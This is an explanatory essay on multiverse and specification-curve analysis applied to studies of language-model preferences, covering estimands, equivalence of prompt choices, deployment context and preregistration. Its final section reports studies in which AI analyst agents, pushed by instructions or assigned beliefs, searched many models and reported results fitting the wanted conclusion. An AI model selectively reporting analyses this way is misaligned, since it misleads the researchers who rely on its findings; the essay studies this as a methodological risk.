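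The usual check on a model's yes-or-no judgement is to ask the opposite question, since a model that answers "yes" to "do you approve?" should answer "no" to "do you oppose?". A model that answers "no" to both may be biased towards the word "no" or towards the position where "no" is printed, and asking both questions in a single printed order can't distinguish these biases. Huang therefore asked both questions with the answers printed in both orders, using 20 moral dilemmas and ten models in 23 configurations, for a total of 1.35 million trials. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that the two questions give consistent answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91 when "yes" came first. Huang's breakdown of this figure implies a score of −0.49 when "no" came first. The average of the two, −0.70, is the bias towards the word "no", and half the difference, −0.21, is the bias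 towards the last position. Printing "yes" first every time would have combined the two biases in one score.

GPT-5.6-Luna at its lowest reasoning setting scored −0.08 on the usual check, which looks like near-perfect consistency. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with the neutral labels A and B and varied the question, the labels and the order independently. The model favoured the affirmative answer by 0.42, the largest such effect of any configuration. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 18 dilemmas, but it is clearly above zero (95% interval 0.27 to 0.58). Claude Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting showed only small effects of every kind, so not every recent model has this problem.

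Some choices act more or less independently. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, for example, found little sign that the effect of question format depended on how they had rewritten the post. A researcher can't know whether choices are independent without crossing them at least once, perhaps on a small sample of questions.

Some choices need no new answers from the model, so a study costs less than its number of specifications suggests. With three parsing rules, three ways to treat refusals and three aggregation rules, the 128 versions of the question become 128 × 27 = 3,456 specifications. If the researcher has kept the full text of every reply, and no refusal rule involves asking again, all 27 analyses can run on the same data, and the researcher pays only to collect answers to the 128 versions.

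## Which specifications answer the same question

Running 3,456 specifications is useful only if their results are comparable. If half measure what a model picks when it must choose and half measure what it picks when it may decline, the results will differ even if all of them are accurate. Social scientists have argued for years about how much of the variation in their own multiverse analyses comes from mixing questions in this way.

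### Equivalence and the estimand

An estimand is the exact quantity a study is meant to estimate. The question "Does the model prefer x to y?" could refer to several estimands. One is the probability that the model replies "A" to a particular prompt in which x is option A. Another is the probability that the model chooses x, averaged over both option orders and all natural wordings of the question. Ten thousand replies to a single prompt would give an almost exact estimate of the first quantity but might still give the wrong answer about the second.

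Suppose a researcher wants to estimate a quantity θ. As the researcher collects more replies under specification s, the estimate settles on some value θ_s. With a limited number of replies it misses that value by a typical amount σ_s, the standard error. Specifications s and t are equivalent for θ when

$$\theta_s = \theta_t = \theta \quad \text{and} \quad \sigma_s = \sigma_t,$$

apart from differences too small to change the conclusion. Choosing between them is then arbitrary, and only chance can separate their results.

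Researchers don't know θ in advance, so they can't check the first condition directly. They have to argue, from what each specification measures, that neither is more likely to give an estimate close to θ. The results can later refute that argument. If two wordings still disagree after thousands of replies each, either at least one of them gives the wrong value for θ or the model has no single θ.

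Economists have a similar problem with robustness checks, the extra regressions they run to show that a result holds up. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (Prallon, 2026) treats each check as a deliberately biased version of the main regression and proposes a "robustness radius" that measures how far the checks' estimands lie from the main regression's estimand. If the radius is large, a check that gives a different answer is weak evidence against the main result.

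### Three ways in which specifications can fail to be equivalent

*A Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021), a psychology paper, gives the fullest guidance on judging whether specifications are equivalent. Del Giudice and Gangestad complain that researchers who run multiverse analyses call their choices arbitrary and rarely explain why. Treating unequal options as equivalent can fill a multiverse with poorly justified specifications. Five choices with two options each produce 32 specifications, and if one option is better every time, only one specification (3%) is fully justified. With three options each, the share falls to 0.4%. The median of such a multiverse is largely uninformative about the quantity of interest.

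Del Giudice and Gangestad describe three kinds of non-equivalence. One is measurement non-equivalence, where some specifications measure the thing of interest better than others. If four questionnaire items each correlate 0.60 with a trait, and their errors are independent, the sum of the four correlates 0.83 with it. Single items should therefore give weaker effects than the full sum when both are in one multiverse. They point to an analysis of teenagers' well-being that included more than 15,000 shortened versions of its questionnaires. For one of those questionnaires, with 25 items, they estimate that a single item has a reliability of 0.14, against 0.80 for the whole. Likewise, an average over ten wordings is a better measure than any one of them, so it doesn't belong beside them as an eleventh option.

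Effect non-equivalence means that the specifications estimate different quantities, often because they adjust for different things. Suppose a drug harms people mainly by damaging their hearts. An analysis that adjusts for heart disease and one that doesn't may both be correct, but the first estimates only the harm the drug does in other ways, while the second estimates the total harm.

Precision non-equivalence means that specifications estimate the same quantity with very different margins of error. In one multiverse of 9,216 meta-analyses comparing two drugs, the number of studies per analysis ranged from five to 42. A preference study has this problem when a model refuses often and one parsing rule discards the refusals, which leaves far fewer answers to analyze.

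Del Giudice and Gangestad then sort decisions into three types. In a type E decision, there is good reason to think the options are equivalent, and the researcher should cross them in one multiverse. In a type N decision, there is good reason to think they are not equivalent. The researcher should use the better option and leave the others out, or analyse them separately if they are interesting in themselves. In a type U decision, the researcher can't say whether the options are equivalent or can't say which is better. Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend running a separate multiverse for each option as open exploration, then asking what further evidence would resolve the uncertainty. The researcher has to defend each classification with evidence or theory.

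They show what this changes with simulated data on 300 patients, in which they set the direct effect of inflammation on depression at 0.20. They first built a multiverse mechanically, combining 19 ways to measure inflammation from four blood markers, 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers into 1,216 specifications. The median estimate was 0.01 and only 27% of the estimates were significant, so a reader would have concluded that inflammation has no effect on depression.

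Much of the distortion came from controlling for fatigue. In the simulation, both inflammation and depression cause fatigue, so adjusting for it creates a spurious negative link between them. Among equally tired patients, those with less inflammation tend to be more depressed, since something else must explain their tiredness. A researcher who didn't know this might reasonably suppose that inflammation causes fatigue and fatigue causes depression. Del Giudice and Gangestad therefore classed fatigue as type U and built two multiverses of six specifications each, one with fatigue as a control and one without. Without fatigue, all six estimates were significant and lay between 0.14 and 0.16, a little below 0.20 because the blood markers are imperfect measures. With fatigue, all six were close to zero.

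They knew the right answer because they had written the simulation. A researcher with real data would not know which of the two multiverses to believe. Separating the two still helps, because it replaces one misleading answer with two conditional ones and identifies the assumption on which they differ.

### How much of the spread comes from different questions

The same effect appears in real data. In a project published in 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 research teams the same data on professional footballers and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.9 to 2.9, where 1 means no difference. The median was 1.31, meaning the odds of a red card were 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest. Silberzahn and colleagues warned against relying on any single team's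 analysis.

The sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl (2021) read the teams' reports and concluded that the teams had answered at least four different questions. Some measured the plain difference in red cards between dark-skinned and light-skinned players. Most tried to isolate discrimination by adjusting for variables such as a player's position. Others looked for the set of factors that best predicted red cards, and some tried unorthodox methods to see what they would find.

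Auspurg and Brüderl then ran 486 specifications on the discrimination question alone, varying which facts about the players they adjusted for and how. Every estimate was above 1. The median was 1.28, and the standard deviation was 0.06, compared with 0.45 among the teams. Part of that difference arises because the teams also prepared the data in different ways, which Auspurg and Brüderl did not vary. The ten teams that had clearly studied discrimination make a fairer comparison. Their estimates had a standard deviation of 0.10, so most of the original spread seems to come from the mixture of questions.

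Specifications can give similar estimates and still all be wrong if they share a gap in the data. All 486 specifications used data that lacked some obvious facts, such as how many minutes each player spent on the pitch. Auspurg and Brüderl calculated that an unmeasured factor with quite weak links to skin tone and red cards would make the effect insignificant, and they think that better data would probably show no discrimination.

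Analysts who agree on a claim to test can still get different results. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five people reanalyse the data for each claim. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result within a set tolerance. A claim stated in words can leave the estimand open, so some of the other 66% may differ partly because the analysts read the question differently.

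Auspurg made a similar criticism of a much larger multiverse in 2025. The political scientists Michael Ganslmeier and Tim Vlandas had varied the samples, outcome measures and statistical models in four areas of research, including the generosity of welfare states. Their Social Policy Association article *Taking stock of welfare state determinants* reports that a great many specifications linked union density, the share of workers who belong to a union, to higher social spending, while many others linked it to lower spending and many showed no significant link. Auspurg reanalysed the data in a letter to PNAS. According to Quantitative Social Research's *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025), an announcement by her institute, she argued that including unjustified models can vastly overstate uncertainty and that a few thoughtful models are a better test than billions of regressions.

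In *Reply to Auspurg*, Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) answer that scholars disagree about which specifications are justified. Political scientists have several respected indices of democracy, and a theory about unions might apply to all rich countries or only to Western Europe. They say that narrowing the set first assumes away the disagreement the analysis is meant to explore. They add that even in Auspurg's restricted set, more than 65% of the estimates for union density were not significant.

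That last point does not refute her criticism, because estimates from a restricted set can agree more closely and still be weak and insignificant. Their point about measurement is harder to answer. An analyst who chooses one index of democracy defines the estimand more precisely, but readers who care about democracy in general may not accept that index as the right one.

### What the analysis is for

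Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman argue in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* that what belongs in a multiverse also depends on its purpose. They distinguish between using a multiverse to criticise a study, to persuade readers and to draw conclusions about the world.

A critic wants to show what the original researchers might have reported had they made other choices, which is why Steegen et al. drew on Durante's earlier papers. The critic can include analyses with different estimands, as long as the original researchers could plausibly have tried them. An ambiguous hypothesis gives researchers one more choice to exploit, and the spread of results across its possible meanings shows how much that choice could have changed what they reported.

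A multiverse analysis persuades readers only if its results mostly agree. Rohrer used a specification curve in 2017 to argue that birth order has almost no effect on narrow personality traits such as risk-taking, and nearly all specifications for most traits supported that conclusion. An analysis also fails to persuade when readers dispute which specifications it should include. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski concluded from a specification curve that digital technology has at most a small association with teenagers' well-being. Jean Twenge and colleagues ran their own curve on the same three datasets and found a substantial negative association for girls who use social media. The two teams were partly estimating different things, since one looked at teenagers and digital technology in general and the other at girls and social media.

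Inference is the most demanding purpose, because the specifications must share an estimand. If they don't, the spread of results mixes uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about the question. Rohrer and colleagues accept the types E, N and U in principle but doubt that they will work well. They expect type U to be common, which would leave readers with many separate multiverses to interpret. They also worry that researchers who haven't committed to a plan in advance could call options equivalent whenever that suits the result. In a blog post about the article, Jessica Hullman sees no reason why researchers should find it easier to agree on a multiverse than on a single analysis. She also warns against using a multiverse to put off hard decisions.

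The same distinction applies to studies of language models. A critic of a finding that a model "prefers" x can fairly include prompts with and without a neutral option in one analysis, because the original researchers could have used either. A researcher who wants to know how strongly the model favours x has to choose one version or report a separate answer for each.

### Sorting the choices in a study of a language model

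Classifying specifications requires an estimand. The estimand for the table below is how often a model picks x over y when a user directly asks which it prefers without assigning it a role, averaged over natural wordings of the question.

| Choice | Type | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | E, if the content stays the same | Cross all wordings |
| Order of two options | N | Always ask in both orders |
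| Neutral option | N | Separate multiverses with and without it |
| Temperature | E for which option wins, N for by how much | Fix it when measuring strength |
| Persona | N for the character, E for the layout of its description | Leave characters out, vary the layout |
| Language | U | One multiverse per language |
| Reasoning before answering | U | One multiverse with it, one without |

Paraphrase is the clearest type E decision, provided the wordings really mean the same thing. One test is whether a researcher would accept a study with the second wording as a repeat of the first. "Which would you prefer?" and "Which would you rather have?" pass this test, but replacing either with "Which is better for the world?" fails it, because someone can want one thing and think another better. Rewriting a personal quarrel in the third person, which flipped 27.3% of verdicts in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's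 data, is harder to classify. The facts stay the same, but the person asking is no longer a party to the quarrel, and advice to someone involved may reasonably differ from a verdict on strangers.

The order of the options is a type N decision, even though nobody has a reason to put x first. Averaging the two orders removes position bias, so the average is a better measure than either order alone. A multiverse that treats "x first" and "y first" as separate options would show a spread that the researcher already knew how to remove.

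Adding a neutral option changes the estimand. A model might pick x 55% of the time when it has to choose. Given a neutral option, it might answer "equal preference" 90% of the time, x 9% and y 1%. Leaving out the neutral answers gives x a 90% share. All three figures for x are correct, but the 55% measures which way the model leans when forced to choose, the 9% measures how often it expresses a preference for x, and the 90% measures how often it favors x when it expresses a preference. Such a difference can produce results like those of Mahajan and colleagues, where this choice moved one model's correlation from about 0.2 to 0.7.

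For temperature, the answer depends on whether the study measures direction or strength. Suppose the model replies with one letter, and at temperature 1 it picks x with probability p. At temperature T the probability becomes

$$p_T = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}.$$

If a model chooses x over y with probability 60% at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability to 69%, and lowering it to 0.25 raises it to 84%. The probability never crosses 50%, so the winner stays the same. In the Bradley–Terry model, changing the temperature to T divides every utility by T, which preserves the ranking but widens the gaps between utilities when T is below 1. Two studies that report how strongly a model favours x therefore have different estimands if they use different temperatures. Dividing by T does not describe models that reason before answering, because temperature then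 changes the reasoning too.

A persona is an instruction to answer as someone else, such as a retired farmer. The result describes the model's picture of retired farmers, so using a persona is a type N decision for a claim about the model's own preference. The layout of the description, such as a paragraph or a list, is type E, but it can still change the result a great deal. *Stop drawing scientific claims from LLM social simulations without robustness audits* found that small changes to the format of personas and the framing of a game's instructions shifted how often models cooperated by up to 76 percentage points. The change that shifted one leading model's cooperation rate by 76 points shifted another's by only one. A researcher who has classed the layout as type E should regard a 76-point shift as a serious problem for the finding.

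A careful translation aims to ask the same question, which suggests type E. But a model may have learned one language from far less text than another, which would make its answers in that language noisier. It may also infer from the language where the user lives and adjust its answer, which would change the quantity being measured. In the study by Labat and colleagues, language moved answers about as much as the order of the options did, but that result alone can't distinguish these explanations. Until someone separates them, the safest course is to run one multiverse per language. A researcher who claims that a model holds the same values in every language can treat the languages as equivalent, because the claim implies that they are.

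Researchers can make a good case for measuring preferences with reasoning on or off. Ajayi and colleagues found that reasoning makes choices more coherent, and a type N decision should favour the more reliable measure. But a more reliable measure is not necessarily more valid. A model that writes three paragraphs before choosing may find considerations that played no part in its immediate answer, in which case its choice is closer to a considered judgement than to a first reaction. Researchers making a claim about how a product behaves should use whichever mode its users have switched on, but those making a general claim about preference have no good grounds for picking one.

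### Deployment context: the hard case

People rarely ask a model which of two countries it prefers, but it makes such choices while writing the articles and video scripts they ask for. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) calls the task a model is carrying out its deployment context, and tests whether the model's preferences stay the same when that context changes. The robustness checks of Mazeika and colleagues had covered changes of form, such as translation, capital letters and unrelated text before the question, but not changes of context.

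Trhlik and colleagues put more than 1.2 million choices to five models: two versions of Llama, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each question appeared in five contexts. According to their project page, the news version opens with "You are writing a news article" and ends by telling the model to write the article and declare which option it prefers. Three others do the same for a Reddit post, a school essay and a vlog script. The neutral version has no opening line and asks for a comparison. The model could write up to 768 tokens before giving its final A or B.

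In one experiment, Trhlik and colleagues asked models to compare 15 countries on questions such as which has better "vibes" or a more interesting culture. They also asked two factual questions, about democracy and life expectancy. For every model, question and pair of contexts, they ran a significance test of whether the model's choices changed between the two contexts. On Llama-3.3-70B they also tested paraphrases and six temperatures from 0 to 1.

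| What changed (Llama-3.3-70B) | Tests with a significant shift | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% |

The figure for temperature is about what chance would produce at the .05 level. If the tests were independent, chance would also produce three or more significant results out of 30 about one time in five. For this model and these questions, paraphrase and temperature behaved like type E decisions, and context did not. Across all five models, the share for context was also 37%, ranging from 25% for the smaller Llama to 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

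The second experiment followed the design of Mazeika and colleagues, with 50 outcomes ranging from saving 100 cats to nuclear war. For each context, Trhlik and colleagues fitted a utility to every outcome and ranked the outcomes by utility. The rankings from two contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts.

Both figures are accurate, but neither is a good summary alone. The correlation is high partly because the list includes outcomes that would be at the top or bottom of almost any ranking. Among outcomes about human life, the correlation between the two least similar contexts averaged 0.71 over the five models, and was 0.42 for Qwen. The 60.8% figure counts an outcome if it moved in any of ten comparisons. In a single comparison, 21.9% of outcomes moved significantly, and the average shift was 2.5 places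 out of 50.

Exchange rates varied more. These are ratios of utilities, such as how much money a model treats as equal to one life. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. For money against human life, the median ratio of highest to lowest was 1.89. Some of this variation must be estimation error, since five noisy estimates would differ even if the true rate were constant. A ratio also becomes erratic when its denominator is close to zero.

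One reading of these results is that context is a legitimate part of the multiverse, and that varying it shows an earlier finding to be fragile. An audit by Francisco Kerche and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT favours the Global North, broadly the richer countries, and presented this as an inherent feature of the technology. If the bias is inherent, it should not matter whether the model is writing a vlog. But all five models leaned further towards the Global South when writing a vlog, and further towards the North under the neutral prompt, than they did on average. The neutral prompt is therefore one context among several, and an audit that uses only that prompt will find more Northern bias than one that uses all five prompts.

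The factual questions support this reading. A country's life expectancy doesn't depend on who is reading about it, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices on that question differed significantly in six of ten comparisons between contexts. Across all models, 31% of tests on factual questions found a significant shift, not far below the 40% on matters of taste. These percentages are a poor guide to the size of the shifts, though. The gap between the average ranks of Northern and Southern countries moved by only 0.4 places on the factual questions, compared with 1.9 on the others. Context seems to add a little error on all questions and cause a much larger shift on those with no correct answer.

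The other reading is that each context poses a different question with its own answer. A person might consistently recommend Brazil in a vlog and Switzerland in a school essay, because the two audiences want different things. The prompts also set different tasks, since the Reddit version tells the model to argue its position and the neutral version asks for a comparison. In all of them, the "you" in "which option you prefer" could mean the model or the post's imagined author. Trhlik and colleagues say that they did not separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. On this reading, pooling the five contexts repeats the mistake in the red-card study, and the spread exaggerates how uncertain each answer is.

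The consistency of the shifts is evidence that prompts in different genres are separate questions. If context only added noise, different models would move in different directions, but all five moved the same way under the vlog and neutral prompts. Models that had learned how people write in each genre would be expected to shift like this. This doesn't support the original claims, though, because a preference that reliably changes with genre can't be a fixed property of the model, even if the answer within each genre is perfectly stable.

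The choice between the readings therefore depends on the claim. A claim about what a model prefers in general covers all its uses, and its natural estimand is a weighted average,

$$\theta = \sum_c w_c\,\theta_c,$$

where θ_c is the result in context c and w_c is the share of use that takes place there. The contexts are then neither equivalent nor irrelevant, but parts of the quantity, and the weights matter. If a model picks Brazil over Switzerland 90% of the time in vlogs and 50% of the time elsewhere, the average is 54% when vlogs make up a tenth of its use and 70% when they make up half. A claim about one use, such as news writing, needs only that context.

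Few researchers know how much weight each context should get, so context is a type U decision for most studies. Following Del Giudice and Gangestad, researchers would run a separate multiverse in each context, crossing wordings and other equivalent choices within it, and then compare the spread of results within contexts with the differences between contexts.

Differences between contexts are worth reporting separately, as the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 show. When writing a school essay, the model ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog and for none in the other three contexts. Pooling all five contexts would give eight cases out of 35, or 23%, which does not match the rate in any single context.

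## Fixing the set of specifications in advance

A set of specifications can favour a wanted result even if every specification in it is defensible, because the median also depends on how many of each kind the researcher includes. Suppose a model picks x over y 70% of the time when the question is short, and 50% of the time when a longer question asks the same thing. The median is 70% in a multiverse with six short wordings and two long ones, and 50% in one with two short and six long. A researcher who has already seen a few answers can tell which kind to add to get the result they want.

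Vaccaro simulated anchoring, the tendency of estimates to drift towards a number just seen, under 2,430 specifications that combined nine models with various system messages, anchors, questions and rules for outliers. On a scale where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ran from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that all showed human-like anchoring and report that the effect holds across models, and readers would take this for a robustness check. Some of the spread probably reflects real differences in anchoring, since a distant anchor may have a stronger effect than a near one, but readers who saw only three results would not know about the spread.

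### The dispute over teenagers and screens

Orben and Przybylski's dispute with Twenge and colleagues shows how much the choice of specifications can matter. In 2019 Orben and Przybylski used three surveys covering 355,358 teenagers in the United States and Britain to test whether those who use more digital technology have lower well-being. Orben reports the full numbers in the thesis chapter *Improving Transparency*.

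Orben and Przybylski varied how they measured well-being and technology use, and whether they adjusted for control variables. They counted the average of any combination of survey questions as a separate measure of well-being, because earlier researchers had picked freely among the questions. This produced 372 specifications for one American survey, 40,966 for the other and 603,979,752 for the British one. They ran 20,004 of the British specifications.

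Each specification yields a β, the difference in well-being, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in technology use. The median β was −0.035 and −0.005 in the two American surveys and −0.032 in the British one. Orben and Przybylski concluded that the association was negative but too small to justify a policy change, since technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. In the British survey, wearing glasses was more negatively associated with well-being than technology use was.

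These medians conceal large differences between kinds of specification, as the British survey shows.

| Specifications included (British survey) | Median β |
|---|---|
| All | −0.032 |
| Well-being reported by parents or other caregivers | about 0 |
| Well-being reported by teenagers | −0.046 |
| With control variables | −0.005 |
| Without control variables | −0.068 |
| Social media only | −0.056 |
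| Electronic games only | 0.013 |

The overall median depends on how many specifications use caregivers' answers and how many use teenagers'. Caregivers answered 25 questions about the teenager's well-being, and the teenagers answered 24 about their own. Each extra question doubles the number of combinations, so caregivers' answers supply two thirds of the 604 million specifications. In the 20,004 that Orben and Przybylski ran, caregivers and teenagers have almost equal shares. Both weightings result from how the combinations were counted, not from a judgement about whose answers are more accurate.

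Twenge and colleagues reproduced these results in 2022 and made four changes. They analysed specific activities such as social media separately instead of combining them with television, separated girls from boys, dropped control variables that technology use might itself affect, and stopped a scale with many subscales from outweighing the others. For girls' social media use, the median β was between −0.11 and −0.24. This association was stronger than those of binge drinking and hard drug use with mental health, and they concluded that it may matter a good deal in practice. In a regression with no other variables, a β of −0.11 would explain about 1% of the variation in well-being, and −0.24 about 6%.

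Each change has a reasonable argument behind it, but some are debatable. One of Orben and Przybylski's controls was how close teenagers were to their parents. If heavy phone use makes teenagers less close to their parents, and this makes them unhappy, controlling for closeness hides part of the harm. If teenagers who are already distant from their parents turn to their phones, leaving closeness out exaggerates the harm. Data from a single point in time can't distinguish these explanations.

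Semken and Rossell (2022), in *Specification Analysis for Technology Use and Teenager Well-Being*, analysed the data in a third way, estimating the association separately for each technology and each measure of well-being. The association varied with the device, the teenager's gender, and whether the teenager or a parent had reported on well-being. They argue against summarising such mixed associations by their median, because associations in opposite directions can cancel out. They also object that the median gives every set of controls equal weight. If a control clearly matters, every specification that omits it is biased, and in one simple simulation the test on the median found a nonexistent effect every time. They instead weight each set of controls by how well the data support it. This takes one decision away from the analyst, but it still can't show whether distance from parents is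 a cause or a consequence of phone use.

Preregistration, which means publishing a plan before collecting or analysing the data, could not easily have prevented this dispute. The surveys were freely available, so researchers could not convincingly show that they hadn't already looked at the data. Orben gives this as a reason for using a specification curve instead. But researchers can also choose the specifications in a curve after seeing the data. Researchers who study a language model are in a better position, because they can publish their plan and then collect new answers.

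### Registering the whole set

Medical researchers have registered clinical trials for decades, and psychologists took up the practice more recently. Vaccaro cites evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results than others. This is consistent with registration curbing selective reporting, but researchers who choose to register may also be more careful in other ways.

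Registering a single specification stops a researcher from switching to a more favourable one, but the result may hold only for that specification. Running a multiverse without registering it lets the researcher leave out specifications with unwelcome results. Short et al. therefore recommend doing both. They want the plan to record how the researchers found the options, which combinations they ruled out and why, which of the rest they judged equivalent, and how they will analyse the results. For a study of whether a model prefers x to y, the main entries might look like this:

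| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Estimand | How often the model picks x when a user directly asks which it prefers |
| Models | Exact versions of five models, all to be reported |
| Wordings | The full text of twelve prompts, with any system message |
| Settings | Temperature 1, no reasoning, 20 answers in each order |
| Parsing rule | Record a reply that is only "A" or "B"; a named judge model classifies the rest |
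| Refusals | Drop them in one version, count them as half a vote in the other |
| Aggregation rule | Win rate in one version, Bradley–Terry utilities in the other |
| Summary | The median result, and the share of specifications that favour x |

The method of summarising the results needs to be fixed in advance as much as the specifications do. Suppose the model picks x 56% of the time in the median specification, 70% of specifications favour x, and the lowest rate in any specification is 41%. A researcher could truthfully report a slight preference, a preference in most specifications, or a preference that reverses under some wordings. Vaccaro suggests registering the rule for combining results along with the set of specifications, whether that rule is a specification curve, a pooled estimate or the worst case.

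Researchers who use Vaccaro's preregistration template have to give more detail than most papers include. They name the exact version of each model and the date of use, because a company may change a model's behaviour without changing its name. They give the full text of every prompt. If another model will score the replies, they also give its version and prompt, and say how they will handle disagreements between judges. They confirm that data collection has not begun, and they commit to reporting every listed model and wording, including those that show no effect.

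The plan can also have stages. For example, a researcher might write that if a model gets fewer than 20% of the pilot questions right, the next stage will add 500 tokens of context. Researchers can depart from the plan if they disclose and justify the changes, and they can run unplanned analyses if they label them as exploratory.

Researchers using the template also report how many prompts they piloted, on which models, and whether the results influenced their hypothesis. Vaccaro gives the example of a researcher who tests fifteen prompts before settling on one, which is often a legitimate way to develop an experiment. But if the model has no preference and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, at least one of fifteen independent tests will show a significant preference 54% of the time.

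Collecting new answers with the winning prompt would expose most of these flukes. But if the prompt reliably pushes the model towards x for some irrelevant reason, such as an odd turn of phrase, the new answers would show the same push. Readers need the pilot history to learn that the other fourteen prompts did not have this effect.

### Objections to registration

Vaccaro quotes the economist John Horton and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that they saw little benefit in preregistration "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". At that price and speed, anyone who doubts a result can test another version.

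Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, because a researcher can try many versions and leave no trace of the search in the published paper. Researchers can also rerun meta-analyses at almost no cost, and registering those in advance now has wide support. Vaccaro's argument is stronger. Sceptics can test other versions, but reviewers with deadlines seldom will, and they may not be able to if the company has changed or withdrawn the model. Horton's point is still a good reason to register a large set of specifications instead of one, since running another version may cost only a dollar.

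A researcher could also try specifications privately and register a set only after finding that it gives the wanted result. Vaccaro answers that the template requires researchers to disclose pilot tests. A researcher could still lie about these tests, but a false statement on the record is riskier than silence, especially where researchers are expected to share their raw outputs.

Registering the plan is only a partial answer, because someone can run a downloaded model on their own computer beforehand without leaving any record. Experiments on people, by contrast, leave records such as payments and ethics approvals. Researchers can make their plan more credible by including something they could not have tried before registering it, such as a model released later or wordings that a colleague writes once the plan is public.

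### When the full cross is too large

Ten choices with three options each give 59,049 versions of a question. Using every version to ask about 100 pairs of outcomes, 20 times each, would take about 118 million queries.

One solution is to run a random sample of specifications. The precision of the result depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the multiverse. If 80% of 500 randomly chosen specifications favour x, the share in the whole multiverse is probably within 3.5 percentage points of that. But a sample can easily miss rare exceptions. If one specification in a thousand reverses the preference, a sample of 500 has a 61% chance of missing all of them, so a researcher who has promised to report the worst case should not rely on a sample.

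Researchers who sample specifications could also draw several samples and keep the one they like best. They can rule this out by registering the random seed, the number from which a computer generates the sample. Orben and Przybylski's sample was only partly random, with 1,607 random combinations of questions, 49 single questions, and 11 questionnaires or combinations from earlier research. The random combinations made up 96% of the measures, so the hand-picked ones could have little effect on the median.

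Short et al. describe another approach, in which researchers run a sample of the specifications and use machine learning to predict the results of the rest. They ask researchers to validate these predictions carefully and to report the computing limits that made prediction necessary.

A fractional design is better suited to finding out which choices matter. The researcher runs part of the full cross, chosen so that the options still appear in balanced combinations. Suppose a study varies the wording (two versions), the answer labels (letters or numbers) and the location of the instructions (user or system message). The full cross has eight versions, and a half design runs four of them. In the invented results below, the wording makes no difference.

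| Labels | Instructions | Picks x, wording 1 | Picks x, wording 2 | Wording used in the half design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | User message | 60% | 60% | 2 |
| Numbers | User message | 54% | 54% | 1 |
| Letters | System message | 56% | 56% | 1 |
| Numbers | System message | 70% | 70% | 2 |

The half design gives the right answer for the labels and the instructions. Numbers average 62% and letters 58%, as in the full cross, and instructions average 63% in the system message and 57% in the user message. But wording 2 averages 65% and wording 1 averages 55%, a ten-point difference that is absent from the full cross.

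The mistake arises because the effect of the labels depends on where the instructions are. Number labels raise the result by 14 points in the system message and lower it by 6 in the user message. The half design uses wording 2 only for letters in the user message and numbers in the system message, so the effect of those combinations looks like an effect of wording. The researcher could not detect this from the four results, but could from the full cross, where the two wording columns are identical.

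Larger fractional designs are safer. In the earlier example with 128 versions of a question, a well-chosen half of them can separate the effects of each choice and each pair of choices, provided that combinations of four or more choices have no effect of their own. A researcher who suspects that these larger combinations matter has to run all 128 versions.

### AI agents as analysts

AI agents can now choose and run specifications themselves, which makes it easier both to search for a wanted result and to build a broad multiverse. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had agents carry out 4,946 analyses of three datasets, including the red-card data. Agents working on the same dataset had the same hypothesis and estimand, but some were told the hypothesis was implausible and others were told to look for support. Depending on the dataset, the share of analyses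 that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the instructions that pushed hardest for support than under the sceptical ones. Another model checked each analysis for validity and rejected 57% of those done under the strongest instructions. Excluding the rejected analyses narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that agents with opposing beliefs reached different, often opposing, conclusions even when the researchers asked only for rigorous analysis. One question was whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and reported one, and its analysis cost about $1.68. Agents with different beliefs gradually moved towards different models, then tended to report a result that fitted their belief. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86%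 of the 160 reports. Human experts judged a sample of 40, and most of them found no major error in 78% of those.

Bertran and colleagues, by contrast, found only modest differences when they told agents that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible but did not tell them to look for support. Miao and colleagues' agents may have diverged more because each had 100 results to choose from.

Miao and colleagues also used the agents to build a multiverse. They pooled the models fitted to the same data by agents that were for, against or neutral on immigration, and kept the 4,392 that passed review. Each model cost about 1.6 cents to produce. Of the estimates, 71% were negative. They measured how unusual a published result is with an m-value, which is twice the share of the agents' results that are at least as extreme in the same tail. Of the results that human research teams reported from these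 data, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from random draws from the agents' set.

Agents can suggest options that a researcher would not have listed. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 choices recovered from Bertran and colleagues' runs did not fit a fixed list of categories. But the agents' habits determine how often each kind of analysis appears, so their set can be biased, as a researcher's can. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt their set with another company's agent, the two sets agreed for 93% of the human results on whether the m-value was below 0.05. This agreement is reassuring, though both agents may have learned the same conventions from similar training data.

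A researcher who uses agents to write the prompts for a preference study should register the agents' exact model and instructions before running them. Bertran and colleagues argue that anyone who publishes an analysis by AI agents should disclose the exact prompts, just as they would share code and data.

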